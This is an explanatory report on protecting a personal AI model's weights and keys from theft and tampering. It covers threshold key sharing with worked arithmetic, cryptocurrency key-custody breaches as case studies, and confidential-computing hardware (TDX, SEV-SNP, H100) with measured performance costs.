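# Decentralised cryptographic networks for protecting a personal AI model from theft and tampering

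## What is being protected, and from whom

A personal AI model is a model that one person has adapted and owns, along with its weights, stored memory and keys. The weights are the numbers learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. An owner without suitable hardware has to run it on a rented or shared machine, whose operator can normally read and change everything on it. Decentralised cryptographic networks reduce this dependence on one operator by dividing the model's keys, and in some designs the model itself, among machines under different operators. Encryption and protected hardware then make it harder for any one operator to copy the model (theft) or to run altered code or a different model in its place (tampering).

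Most parts of these networks are older than large language models. Adi Shamir published a method in 1979 for splitting a secret among several holders, and the mobile phone industry first standardised protected regions inside processors in 2006. The use of protected regions for AI is newer, because the graphics processors (GPUs) that run models gained comparable protection only with NVIDIA's Hopper generation.

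### The example, and what its owner can lose

As an example, one person has fine-tuned (further trained) an openly available language model on her own letters and notes. The model has 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each, so its weights fill 16 GB. It is stored on an encrypted disk and runs on a rented GPU in somebody else's building. The disk's key is held by a key management service (KMS), which generates keys and controls which machines receive them. The service has five members, each running one machine.

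The weights are the obvious target. A 16 GB file crosses a one-gigabit connection in a little over two minutes, and nobody can recall a copy once it exists. If the model is built on a public base, the private part may be much smaller. *SecureInfer* (2025), a design for running models on phones and other small devices, lists adapters as a separate asset. Adapters are small sets of added weights that hold only what fine-tuning changed. The paper also lists the intermediate numbers that the model computes while answering.

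The owner may care more about protecting her prompts, the model's answers and its stored memory than its weights. If the model signs messages, logs in to services or pays for things on her behalf, it also holds keys, and a thief who has those keys can impersonate the model without running it. She can replace stolen keys, but she can't undo the disclosure of her prompts, the answers or the stored memory.

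A personal model's owner can also lose correct behaviour or availability without anything leaving the machine. The runtime, meaning the software and hardware that load the weights and answer requests, might serve a cheaper model, follow instructions that someone else has added, or stop. Protected hardware does not prevent it from stopping. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* acknowledges that an infrastructure operator can refuse to schedule a workload or terminate it. Keeping the disk key elsewhere adds another point of failure, because the model cannot restart while the key service is unreachable.

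Ownership is simpler for a personal model than in commercial AI. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by a security company and an AI developer, distinguishes the model owner, the data owner who sends prompts, and the service provider, none of whom trusts the other two. The owner of a personal model is usually also the data owner, so most of the conflict is between her and whoever supplies the machines.

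### Data at rest, in transit and in use

Three cryptographic tools recur throughout this report. An encryption key is a number used to scramble data so that only someone with the matching key can restore it. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. A hash is a fixed-length value computed from a file. Yin, Martin and colleagues (2003), in *Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services*, require that nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash or work back from the hash to the file. A digital signature is a number computed from a message with a private key. Anyone with the public key can use the signature to confirm who signed the message and that nobody has changed it since.

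The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) defines three states of data. Data is at rest when it is in storage, in transit when it is crossing a network, and in use when it is being processed. In the example, disk encryption protects the 16 GB file at rest, and the encryption used for ordinary web traffic protects a prompt in transit from the owner's laptop.

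Neither helps once the model starts to answer. To produce each word or word fragment, the GPU multiplies numbers derived from the prompt by the weights, and ordinary multiplication needs the unencrypted values. The runtime therefore decrypts the weights into memory and keeps them there for as long as the model runs. Memory also holds the prompt in readable form and, at least for a time, the disk key. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, says in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that a cloud provider can read the memory of its customers' ordinary virtual machines without restriction. The European Union's data protection supervisor adds in *Confidential computing* that someone with this access can modify the data as well as read it, which exposes the model to tampering as well as theft.

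### Seven attackers

ANSSI distinguishes four kinds of attacker: another customer on the same machine, a malicious administrator, someone with physical access, and the manufacturer or its supply chain. A personal model on a network of machines needs finer categories. Below, "node" means one machine in a network.

| Attacker | Position | What the attacker can try |
|---|---|---|
| Storage thief | Copies disks, backups or cloud storage, without access to the running machine | Take the encrypted 16 GB file and look for the key |
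| Host operator with software control | Runs a node and administers its operating system | Read or change memory, start altered code, switch the machine off |
| Physical attacker | Can open the machine and attach equipment | Read memory chips and the wiring between components |
| Colluding nodes | Operators of several nodes who pool what they hold | Reassemble a divided key, or agree on a false answer |
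| Software supplier | Writes, builds or distributes part of the runtime | Add code that leaks the weights |
| Hardware vendor or state | Makes the processor, or can compel its maker | Copy the secret keys inside the chip |
| Ordinary user of the model | Sends prompts and reads answers | Imitate the model or draw out its stored memory |

One company can hold several of these positions. A cloud provider stores the disk, administers the host and owns the building. If the model's owner also uses the provider's key service, she has to trust the provider completely, whatever hardware it offers. That is why, in the example, she places the disk key with five outside members.

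Encryption largely protects against theft from storage today. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that thieves may keep an encrypted copy until the key service fails or someone breaks the cipher. The wait is worthwhile for them because personal letters can stay sensitive for a lifetime.

Much of the research assumes a less hostile host operator than the one in the table. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) assumes the cloud is "honest-but-curious", meaning that it follows the protocol but reads whatever it can, because customers would abandon a provider caught tampering. *SpliTEE* (2026) makes the same assumption about the provider's GPU. The assumption is reasonable for a large cloud company but much weaker for an anonymous node. *Privacy-Preserving Decentralized AI with Confidential Computing* (Lee, António and Khan, 2024), which describes the Atoma network, notes that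 participants in an open network may face no strict regulation and have no reputation to lose. The host operator in this report may therefore break the protocol as well as read data. Another customer on the same machine starts with less power than the operator, but gains the operator's powers by breaking out of their virtual machine.

The main defence against this attacker is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor feature that shields a program or virtual machine from the rest of the computer and from its administrator. ANSSI recommends TEEs as an additional layer but judges them insufficient against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks.

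The authorities disagree about physical attackers. The Confidential Computing Consortium counts monitoring the memory bus, the wiring between processor and memory, among the basic physical attacks that confidential computing should address. It excludes only long or invasive work, such as probing a chip with an electron microscope. ANSSI reports that hardware vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks from their security targets. An owner who relied on the Consortium's list would therefore expect protection that the vendors do not promise. *CloakLM* (2026) reverses the usual division of trust by treating the host's operating system as trusted and the hardware around it as untrusted. It cites an earlier attack, Hermes, that reconstructed a neural network exactly by recording traffic between the main processor and the GPU.

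Colluding nodes matter wherever a guarantee depends on how many nodes misbehave. Yin and colleagues let the adversary coordinate faulty machines in any way, but assume a known limit on how many are faulty. Cryptography cannot enforce that limit, which depends on who the operators are and how they joined.

A malicious software supplier can attack without access to the owner's machine, because the owner installs the harmful code herself. Zhou, Wang and Yin (2025) treat developers and administrators as possible adversaries in *Dstack*, a framework for running applications in TEEs, and list malicious dependencies among the threats. Attackers can also target the tools used to build a program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a 2016 demonstration in which build tools for protected programs were downloaded from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, so anyone able to intercept the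 traffic could have replaced them.

The protections claimed for TEEs do not cover attacks by the hardware vendor, a state or, according to ANSSI, anyone powerful enough to coerce a supplier.

An ordinary user of the model has the least access of any attacker, but can still train an imitation by collecting enough prompts and answers. *SpliTEE* declares this attack out of scope, while *SecureInfer* slightly alters the model's outputs to make it harder. The attack is mainly a concern for owners who let other people, such as relatives or customers, query the model.

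### Why more machines help integrity and harm secrecy

The standard way to make a computer service dependable is to run the same program on several machines and have the user accept an answer that enough of them give. Yin and colleagues found that adding copies makes it harder for an attacker to corrupt the service, but also raises the chance that at least one copy has an exploitable flaw. An attacker who wants to steal a secret needs to break into only the weakest machine.

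Suppose that five machines each hold the whole secret, and that an attacker compromises each one independently with probability 5%. The secret stays safe only if all five hold out:

Chance of a leak = 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 22.6%

Chance that all five lie together = 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0000003, or about 3 in 10 million

The probability of a leak would be 5% with one machine and 64% with twenty. The risk to integrity depends on how the owner combines the machines' answers. If she accepts a majority, three dishonest machines are enough to give her a false answer, and the risk is about 1 in 860. If she requires unanimity, the risk falls to 3 in 10 million, but any one compromised machine can then block her, so the risk to availability is the same 22.6%.

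These figures depend heavily on the machines being compromised independently. If all five run identical software and the 5% is the chance of one shared flaw, they are all compromised together, so the risk of a leak drops to 5% and the risk of five matching false results rises to 5%. Varied software therefore improves integrity but weakens secrecy, just as extra machines do.

Secret Network, a blockchain for private transactions, shows this effect in practice. Every validating node kept the same master key inside a TEE. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* describes how researchers extracted that key in 2022. They bought an inexpensive PC with a publicly known processor flaw and registered it by following the network's ordinary instructions. With the key, they could have decrypted every private transaction since that chain began. The network's developers estimated that about 4% of registered nodes were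 potentially vulnerable, but an attacker needed only one to get the key. The ledger's integrity was unaffected because the key alone was not enough to forge it.

The same asymmetry limits what checking can achieve for AI. Lee and colleagues describe protocols that catch wrong answers by having other nodes verify the work, but note that these leave prompts and weights unprotected. A threshold scheme avoids the whole-copy problem for keys by splitting a key so that a set number of holders must cooperate and any smaller group learns nothing. The 16 GB of weights are harder to protect this way because the GPU has to compute with them.

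### Permissionless and decentralised

A network is permissionless if any machine that passes an automatic check can join without anyone's approval. Decentralisation concerns who controls the machines already in the network. *Systematizing Decentralization and Privacy* (Troncoso, Danezis and colleagues, 2017) defines a decentralised system as one in which several authorities control different components and no authority has everyone's full trust. But the term has no settled definition. *Defining Decentralization* (Szeląg, Abadi and Naseri, 2026) finds that authors often confuse it with distribution, which only means placing parts on many machines. The paper proposes stating each time what is decentralised and in what respect, such as ownership or authority.

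The key service in the example could have any of these properties without the others. Five servers that one company rents in one data centre are distributed, but the company controls them all, so they lack the independence assumed above. Five universities that admit members only by vote are decentralised but not permissionless. An open network in which one investor has registered most of the nodes is permissionless but, in practice, centralised.

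Secret Network later restricted who could join, though many operators still ran it. After researchers showed that a person with physical access to certain Intel servers could forge proof of running genuine protected code, the network stopped accepting new nodes and drew up a list of trusted ones. Passing an automatic check was no longer enough to join. Open admission weakens secrecy because an attacker can add the network's weakest machine.

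### How the parts fit together when the model starts

A processor has to read the start-up software before it can run it, so that software normally sits on disk unencrypted. ANSSI concludes that it must contain no secrets, so the disk key has to arrive after the machine has started, and only once something outside the machine has checked what is running. That check is attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of what it has loaded. The example follows the order below, which combines the key-release design of Pattern Labs and Anthropic with the start-up sequence that Zhou and colleagues describe.

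1. The owner encrypts the weights and stored memory, uploads them, and gives the key service the hashes of the runtime she has approved.
2. The host operator starts a confidential virtual machine, which is a whole virtual machine inside a TEE. As each layer of software loads the next, hardware registers record its hash. These hashes are the measurements.
3. The virtual machine generates a fresh pair of keys. The processor signs a document, the quote, that contains the measurements and the new public key.
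4. Each member of the key service checks the signature and compares the measurements with the approved ones.
5. If enough members agree, the service encrypts the disk key with the new public key and sends it. The host operator relays the message but cannot open it.
6. The virtual machine unlocks the disk and loads the 16 GB of weights into protected GPU memory.
7. The owner's laptop checks a quote in the same way, opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE, and sends the first prompt.

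If the members approve the wrong machine, no later step can take the key back.

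## Splitting a key among several holders

In the example, the key service uses a threshold scheme that lets any three of its five members release the disk key. Shamir (1979) designed such a scheme in *How to Share a Secret* because a single well-guarded copy of a key can be lost in one accident, while extra copies give a thief more places to look. His scheme divides the key into numbers called shares, one for each holder.

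### Shares as points on a line

Take a secret of 7 and three holders, any two of whom may recover it. All the arithmetic is modulo 13, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 13. The dealer, meaning whoever does the splitting, draws a random number, here 5, and forms a line:

f(x) = 7 + 5x (mod 13)

The secret is the line's value at x = 0. Holder 1 receives f(1) = 12. Holder 2 receives f(2) = 17, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 13, and holder 3 receives f(3) = 22, which leaves 9.

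Two points determine a line, so holders 1 and 3 can recover the secret together. The value changes by 9 − 12 = −3 between x = 1 and x = 3, so the slope is −3 ÷ 2. Modulo 13, −3 equals 10, so the slope is 10 ÷ 2 = 5. Moving back from x = 1 to x = 0 gives the secret, 12 − 5 = 7.

Holder 1 knows only that the line has the value 12 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 12. If the secret were 1, the slope would be 11, and so on through all 13 candidates. Each candidate fits exactly one slope, and the dealer drew the slope at random, so every candidate remains as likely as before. A faster computer doesn't help, because the share contains no information about the secret. Ordinary encryption is weaker in this respect because it relies on the attacker not having enough computing power.

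For a 256-bit disk key, the dealer replaces 13 with a prime number larger than the key. For a threshold of three, the dealer replaces the line with a parabola that has two random coefficients, because two points do not determine a parabola. Each share is still about as long as the key.

### Creating a key that nobody has held

The dealer knows the secret. That does no harm when the owner splits a disk key that she made herself. It matters for a long-lived key with which a service protects many customers, since a dealer who kept a copy could decrypt everything alone. Distributed key generation removes the dealer. With the same small numbers it works like this:

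1. Each member draws a random line in private. Member 1 draws 2 + 3x, member 2 draws 4 + x, and member 3 draws 1 + x.
2. Each member sends every other member one value of its line, at the recipient's number. Member 1 keeps 5 from its own line and receives 5 from member 2 and 2 from member 3.
3. Each member adds up what it has. Member 1 gets 12. Member 2 gets 8 + 6 + 3 = 17, which leaves 4. Member 3 gets 11 + 7 + 4 = 22, which leaves 9.
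4. Each member also publishes its line's coefficients in a disguised form that nobody can feasibly reverse. The others use these to check the values they received, and combine the disguised constants into the service's public key.

The results are again the shares of 7 + 5x, because the three private lines add up to it. The secret is 2 + 4 + 1, but no machine ever did that addition. In step 4, a member who publishes last could look at the others' values and choose its own to influence the key, so careful protocols make everyone commit to a choice before anyone reveals one.

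NEAR, a blockchain whose independent operators jointly sign transactions on other chains, generates its key shares without a trusted dealer. Creating a key can require more members than using it. Ripple's *Multi-party computation (MPC) overview* describes a custody product in which three of four nodes can sign, but all four must take part in creating an account.

### Decrypting without assembling the key

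One of Shamir's examples was a company that signs its cheques digitally. Any three executives insert their cards into a device, which rebuilds the signing key, uses it and destroys it. Whoever controls the device while it holds the key can copy it. Threshold decryption avoids rebuilding the key by having each holder apply its share separately and return a partial result.

Suppose the service's private key is 7, with the shares 12, 4 and 9. The owner encrypts her disk key with the service's public key and stores the result beside the disk. It consists of a number c, which comes from a random choice of hers, and the disk key hidden behind a mask equal to c⁷. She can compute the mask from the public key and her random choice without knowing the 7. Everyone else needs the private key, or enough shares of it:

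1. The machine that needs the disk key sends c to the members.
2. Member 1 returns c¹², and member 3 returns c⁹. At real key sizes nobody can feasibly work out the exponent from the reply, so the shares stay secret.
3. The machine raises the first reply to the power 8 and the second to the power 6, and multiplies them. The exponents add up to 12 × 8 + 9 × 6 = 150. In the arithmetic these systems use, exponents wrap around just as the shares do, and 150 leaves 7 modulo 13. The product is c⁷, the mask.

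The multipliers 8 and 6 depend only on which members replied, and serve the same purpose as the earlier slope calculation. The machine removes the mask to get the disk key, but it gains nothing that would open another customer's disk. A wrong value from any member would spoil the result, so practical schemes also require each member to prove that it used its proper share. Key services separately check attestation to decide when a member should answer.

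### Renewing the shares

An attacker can break into one holder this year and another the next, keeping each stolen share until there are enough to recover the key. Shamir already suggested that holders counter this by switching to shares from a new curve with the same secret, because shares from different curves cannot be combined.

In the example, the members add the line 0 + 4x to the old one. Its values are 4, 8 and 12, so the shares change from 12, 4 and 9 to 3, 12 and 8. The secret stays at 7 because the added line is zero at x = 0. An attacker who stole holder 1's old share, 12, and now steals holder 3's new one, 8, computes a slope of −2 and a secret of 14, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 13. This is the wrong secret, and the attacker has learned nothing. As in key generation, every member contributes part of the added line, so no single member knows all of it.

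Renewing the shares greatly reduces the risk of key theft over the life of a personal model. Suppose that an attacker needs three of five shares and has a 5% chance each year of breaking into each member, independently of the others. Without renewal, the attacker has a 40% chance of holding any given share after ten years, and a 32% chance of holding enough to recover the key. With yearly renewal, the ten-year risk of losing the key falls to about 1.2%. The 1.2% figure assumes that members delete their old shares and evict any intruder at each renewal, because an intruder who is still on the machine can read the new share.

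Renewing the shares leaves the encrypted disk as it is, while replacing the key means encrypting everything again. Zhou and Yin warn in the discussion of *Early Thoughts on Decentralized Root-of-Trust*, their proposal for a threshold key service, that re-encryption takes time and usually interrupts the application. A new key also doesn't protect an encrypted copy that somebody took earlier, because the old key still opens it. A developer at Oasis, a blockchain network, says in the same discussion that its key managers can renew shares using a protocol called CHURP and keep them inside TEEs.

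### The arithmetic of three out of five

Keep the 5% chance of compromise per member. There are ten ways to choose three members out of five, so the chance that an attacker gets enough shares is:

Exactly three: 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² ≈ 0.113%

Four or five: 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.003%

The total is about 0.12%, against 22.6% for five whole copies.

Now add a 1% chance of an event that compromises every member at once, such as a flaw in software that they all run or a stolen password for a hosting account that they all use:

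0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00116 ≈ 1.1%

The shared event accounts for nine-tenths of the total risk, so adding members barely reduces that total. With nine members and a threshold of five, the independent part of the risk falls to 0.003%, but the total only falls to 1.0%. An owner choosing a key service therefore gains more from asking what its members have in common than from asking how many there are.

The same calculation applies to members who are offline. If each is unreachable 5% of the time, independently, there is again a 0.12% chance that three or more are missing and the service cannot respond. The two risks are equal only because the threshold of three is the midpoint of five. Moving the threshold lowers one risk and raises the other.

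| Members needed | Attacker gets enough shares | Too few members online |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

Offline members usually come back, but if they have lost their shares for good, the owner loses access to the disk. Shamir's scheme lets one person hold several shares, so the owner could keep three extra ones in a safe at home and recover the key without the service, though this gives thieves another place to steal the key from.

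Which organisation holds each share matters as much as the threshold. Ripple runs two of the four nodes in its arrangement, and the customer runs the other two. With a threshold of three, neither side can sign alone, but either can block signing by switching off both of its nodes.

### When one intruder reached enough keys

Most of the public record on split custody comes from cryptocurrency, where a stolen key leads to a visible loss that can be measured in money. The classic case is a bridge, which holds money on one blockchain while its users trade claims to that money on another.

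Ronin was the bridge for the online game Axie Infinity, which Sky Mavis runs. It had nine validators, each with its own key, and any five signatures could release funds. (This is multisignature, which uses several complete keys instead of shares of one, but the threshold works the same way.) According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), Sky Mavis controlled four of the nine. In November 2021, Axie DAO, an organisation that ran another validator, gave Sky Mavis permission to sign on its behalf during a busy period. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. In March 2022 an attacker who had compromised a Sky Mavis employee took over the four validators and used the leftover permission to get the fifth signature. The attacker withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million of the dollar-linked token USDC, which Fortune (2022) valued at more than $600 million. Sky Mavis noticed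 the theft six days later. Ronin later admitted in *Back to Building* that Sky Mavis had no proper tracking of large withdrawals.

The small number of validators, which Ronin named as the root cause, seems to be only part of the explanation. Nine would have been a reasonable number if nine organisations had guarded them separately, and adding more on Sky Mavis's own systems would not have made the bridge safer. Sky Mavis had also set the threshold at five to keep the bridge running, because some nodes kept falling behind. After the theft it raised the threshold to eight. If each validator were offline 5% of the time, that change would raise the chance of the bridge stalling from 0.003% to 7%.

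Multichain, another bridge, did use a split key. Its terms promised that its nodes were "incapable of one-person control", according to the claimant in the Singapore High Court's *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (2024). The judge relied mainly on the claimant's version because Multichain did not take part. But Multichain's team had already said, in a July 2023 statement reported by The Block, that the servers running the nodes were all under the personal cloud account of its chief executive, Zhaojun, so one person controlled all the shares.

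Multichain lost availability after Chinese police detained its CEO, Zhaojun, in May 2023. The node operators lost access to their own servers, and the team could not repair the bridge. In early July an unknown party moved about $130 million out. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Multichain finally confirms their CEO was arrested in China* recounts that Zhaojun's sister moved another $107 million days later, which the team said was to keep it safe. The police then arrested her as well.

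A flaw in shared software can expose the key even when the operators are separate. A year before the collapse, Verichains' advisory on Multichain (2022) described a flaw in the signing program that every node ran. The flaw let an attacker who took part in a single signing session extract the key.

Two larger thefts followed in which the attackers did not need to collect keys. In February 2025 the exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion from a wallet with six signers. Yellow's *Biggest Crypto Exploits Of 2025–2026* describes how attackers altered the web page where the signers reviewed transactions, and three of the six approved the theft believing it was routine. The signers were independent people who still held their own keys, but they all relied on the same page to see what they were signing.

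Binance, the largest exchange, lost more than $6.3 billion on 29 October 2026. Its exposed wallet used a split key, according to The Geek's *Как хакеры украли $6,3 млрд в криптовалюте*, but Binance ran the signing system that used it. The attackers tricked an employee with a fake job interview, then used an internal AI tool to reach other engineers' computers and the signing infrastructure, according to the company's account in The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026). Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack* relays a reconstruction by the analytics firm TRM Labs, which concluded that the system itself signed for the attackers. Binance also said that the split slowed its defence, because it had no single key to cancel the permissions the attackers had planted. It has since recovered or frozen about $2.85 billion.

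A personal model's key service could fail in the same way if all five members run the same program to decide whether a machine may have the disk key. One error in that program could make all five approve a machine they should refuse.

### Why collusion can leave no trace

Ronin's operator took six days to notice that $600 million had been stolen. Misuse of a decryption key is harder to notice because nothing goes missing. Three dishonest members can copy their shares to a laptop, combine them and decrypt a stored copy of the owner's disk key. They send no request to the service, so there is no record in its logs, and their shares still work afterwards.

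Someone who finds the recovered key for sale also cannot tell which members stole it, because different pairs of shares produce the same key. Shares 12 and 4 give the secret 7, and so do shares 4 and 9.

A recent attack on Chainflip, an exchange that moves assets between blockchains, shows how little evidence a theft can leave. On 21 November 2026 an attacker took about $12.6 million from two of its vaults. Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes the theft to stolen validator key shares and says that the attacker produced valid signatures outside the network. As The Block's *Chainflip's FLIP drops 34% after attacker drains $4.86 million from vault* (2026) explains, 150 validators held shares and 100 had to cooperate, under a key that changed every three days. The signature on the Ethereum theft was valid, but the bookkeeping around the key exposed it, because its serial number had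 39 digits when ordinary withdrawals were at about 315,000. An attacker who had used the next number in the sequence would have looked more like an ordinary user.

A hundred unrelated break-ins are implausible, whoever the attacker was. If each of 150 validators had an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance of 100 or more being compromised would be below 1 in 10⁹⁰. Either many validators shared something, such as an operator, a host or a program, or a flaw let the attacker succeed with fewer shares.

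Cryptographers have proposed ways to make leaked shares traceable. Goyal, Song and Srinivasan introduced traceable secret sharing in 2021 for cases where fewer holders than the threshold sell their shares. Boneh, Partap and Rotem made it much more efficient in 2024, with shares only twice as long as the secret. In their setting, the sellers hide their shares in a program that outputs the secret once a buyer supplies the remaining shares needed to reach the threshold. An investigator runs the program on chosen inputs and uses the outputs to identify whose shares it contains.

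This fails once the sellers reach the threshold, because they can then sell the bare key. The same three researchers therefore proposed threshold decryption with traitor tracing, in which decryption programs built from different members' shares can be told apart. An investigator with such a program can identify at least some of the members who built it. Both methods need a leaked program to examine, so they discourage selling access more than they detect theft. For example, if three members secretly decrypt one disk key and keep it, there is no program for an investigator to examine.

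Zhou and Yin would make collusion harder by running each member's software in a TEE. Colluding members would then have to break several TEEs as well as agree to cheat.

### After the key has reached the machine

All of this protects the disk key only until somebody uses it. The machine that runs the model needs the weights in readable form, so it has to receive the whole key. An attacker who can read that machine's memory then needs no shares or help from the members. A commenter on Zhou and Yin's proposal makes the same objection, that security depends on the machine's hardware once the nodes send it the key.

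*Key Management Protocol For Decentralized Root-of-Trust*, a follow-up by Zhou and Yin, describes a way to limit the damage from a compromised machine. The service derives a separate key for each application and each period from one root key. A compromised machine exposes only its own application's keys, and the service can withhold the next period's key from it. This suits data that keeps changing, such as the model's stored memory, because a machine that is cut off cannot read later entries. It does much less to protect weights, because they stay the same from one period to the next and a thief has to copy them only once.

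Splitting works better for keys that the model uses for signing. Members can produce a signature jointly, much as they decrypt jointly, so the key the model uses to log in or pay for things never has to exist on the machine. An intruder who controls the machine can still request signatures in the model's name, as Binance's loss shows. But the intruder doesn't get the key, and the members can refuse further requests.

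The equivalent for the weights would be to compute on them while they are still split, which is possible but takes far more computing resources than ordinary inference. Without that, the members can only refuse to release the disk key at the next restart, and a host operator who has already copied the weights no longer needs the key.

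## Isolating the running model in protected hardware

Once the disk key has arrived, the model's secrecy depends on the hardware that runs it. In data centres, this protection comes mainly from two processor features, Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP). Each runs a confidential virtual machine, which holds the owner's operating system, the model's runtime and her data. The host operator creates virtual machines with a program called a hypervisor, which can ordinarily read all their memory. TDX and SEV-SNP block that access but still let the hypervisor manage the machine.

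### Keeping the host out of memory

The processor encrypts the virtual machine's data before writing it to the memory chips and decrypts it when reading it back, using a key that the hypervisor cannot access. A host operator who copies the example machine's memory gets 16 GB of encrypted weights.

Encryption alone did not keep the operator out. AMD's first version, SEV, still let the hypervisor choose which page of physical memory lay behind each address the virtual machine used. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) cites earlier work in which Morbitzer and colleagues swapped pages to extract a virtual machine's entire memory. Suppose the owner's virtual machine serves a public status page. The hypervisor can redirect the memory address of the status page to physical memory that holds model weights, then request the status page like any visitor. The virtual machine decrypts the weights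 and sends them out.

SEV-SNP blocks this with an ownership check. The reverse map table records the owner of each 4 KB page of memory and how the page may be used, and the hardware checks the table when anything on the machine tries to use a page. A separate security processor on the same chip, running only AMD's firmware, fills in the table at start-up and creates the confidential virtual machines. In Intel's TDX, Intel-signed software keeps the equivalent records. It runs on the main processor rather than a separate one, in a mode that the hypervisor cannot enter.

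The host operator keeps considerable control. Through the hypervisor, the operator decides when the virtual machine runs and when to interrupt it. Schlüter and colleagues mention a published tool, SEV-Step, that advances a confidential virtual machine one instruction at a time so that an observer can study it. The host also supplies every disk block and carries every network packet, so the virtual machine has to encrypt its own disk and connections. The host controls the firmware that sets up the motherboard before any operating system loads. AMD and Intel both treat that firmware as untrusted, so their own code must check the setup.

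Intel's older Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect only part of one application, in an enclave that even the operating system cannot access. The owner therefore has to trust less code than with TDX, but developers had to divide their programs into protected and unprotected parts or run them on a special compatibility layer. TDX accepts an ordinary Linux system with the model already installed, but the owner must trust that whole system. Intel announced in October 2026 that its coming Diamond Rapids processors will be the last with SGX. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* attributes the decision to customers' preference for protecting whole virtual machines, and reports that security updates will continue into the early 2030s. Networks that built their key services on SGX have until then to move.

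### From the disk to the GPU

An 8-billion-parameter model can run on the main processor alone, but a GPU answers much faster. NVIDIA's H100, a GPU of the Hopper generation, extends the protected area to a second chip. It works only alongside a processor that already has a TEE. The weights travel like this:

1. The confidential virtual machine reads encrypted blocks from the disk that the host supplies, and decrypts them into its protected memory.
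2. NVIDIA's driver, inside the virtual machine, checks that the GPU is genuine and agrees on a fresh encryption key with it.
3. The driver encrypts the weights again with that key and places them in a bounce buffer, a stretch of ordinary memory that both the virtual machine and the GPU can reach. The host can read the buffer but finds only ciphertext.
4. The GPU copies the data from the buffer, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. The GPU refuses requests from the host to read that region.

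The owner's prompts, the instructions for the GPU and the model's answers all pass through the same buffer. Copying and encrypting this data causes much of the slowdown in confidential mode.

The H100 does not encrypt its own memory. It relies on blocking access to the memory and on housing the memory chips in the same package as the processor. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, consider this weaker than TDX, which always encrypts memory outside the processor. They also object that NVLink, the fast connection between NVIDIA's GPUs, carries data between H100s unprotected, so a confidential deployment of a model too large for one GPU has to send that traffic through the main processor instead.

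The penalty is larger still between separate machines. Confidential GPU machines could exchange data at only about 3 GB per second, compared with 40 GB per second for ordinary ones, because they could not use the direct network path. This hardly matters when sending the 16 GB model across once, which would take 5.3 seconds instead of 0.4. The slowdown matters a great deal when a model is divided among machines, because they have to exchange data for every word it produces.

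NVIDIA's next generation, the B100, encrypts both the GPU's memory and the NVLink connection. When Chrapek and colleagues did their tests, no cloud provider offered it in confidential mode, so they could not measure how much this encryption slows it down. They expected the effect to be noticeable, because memory encryption caused much of the slowdown they had found on ordinary processors. Intel and AMD are separately working on ways for a GPU to reach protected memory without a bounce buffer. Intel calls its version TDX Connect and has not given a release date.

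The example model avoids most of these problems because, at 16 GB, it fits easily on one H100. The tested version of the H100 has 94 GB of memory.

### What the protection costs

Chrapek and colleagues ran the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2 on Intel servers, with and without protection. They then ran the smallest on a rented H100. Most of the single-processor measurements used prompts of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) and answers of 128.

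| Set-up | Compared with | Performance loss |
|---|---|---|
| SGX, one processor | The same machine without virtualisation | 4.8–6.2% |
| TDX, one processor | The same machine without virtualisation | 5.5–10.7% |
| TDX, one processor | An ordinary virtual machine | 3.0–7.0% |
| TDX, two processors | The same machine without virtualisation | 12.1–23.8% |
| H100 in confidential mode | An ordinary rented H100 | 4.4–7.5% |

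The H100 figure is best compared with the third row, since the researchers could not rent a GPU without virtualisation. On that comparison, protection reduces performance about as much on a GPU as on a processor. The team also ran five other models to check the processor results, including Llama 3 8B, the closest match to the model in the example. The five models' losses ranged from 3.1% to 13.1%.

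Performance is worse on two processors because data passing between them must be encrypted, and because Intel's drivers did not follow instructions about which processor's memory to use. The second problem raised SGX's overhead to as much as 230%. The 70-billion-parameter model needed both processors, and its delay per token rose above 200 milliseconds, which is roughly the pace at which people read. The smaller models stayed well below that.

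The loss shrinks when the machine processes many requests together in a batch. With 16-bit weights, TDX reduced throughput by 7–10% for small batches and by 4–7% for batches of around 512 requests, because the processor does more arithmetic in large batches for each number it fetches from encrypted memory. A commercial service can fill batches that large, but the owner of a personal model usually sends one prompt at a time, so her losses should be near the top of the range.

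She may gain more from her choice of chip. For small batches and short prompts, Chrapek and colleagues found that generating the same text cost up to twice as much on a confidential H100 GPU as on a processor with TDX, although the GPU was much faster. The two cost the same at 128 simultaneous requests. Long prompts also favour the GPU. With four requests at a time, doubling the prompt length turned the processor's 86% cost advantage into a 10% disadvantage. So an owner who asks short questions could save money by doing without a GPU, while one whose model rereads years of letters before each answer probably could not. Searching stored documents adds little overhead by itself, as a complete retrieval system, including its database, ran 6–7% slower inside TDX.

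These are modest prices for shutting out the host operator, provided that the protection holds.

### Reading the ciphertext

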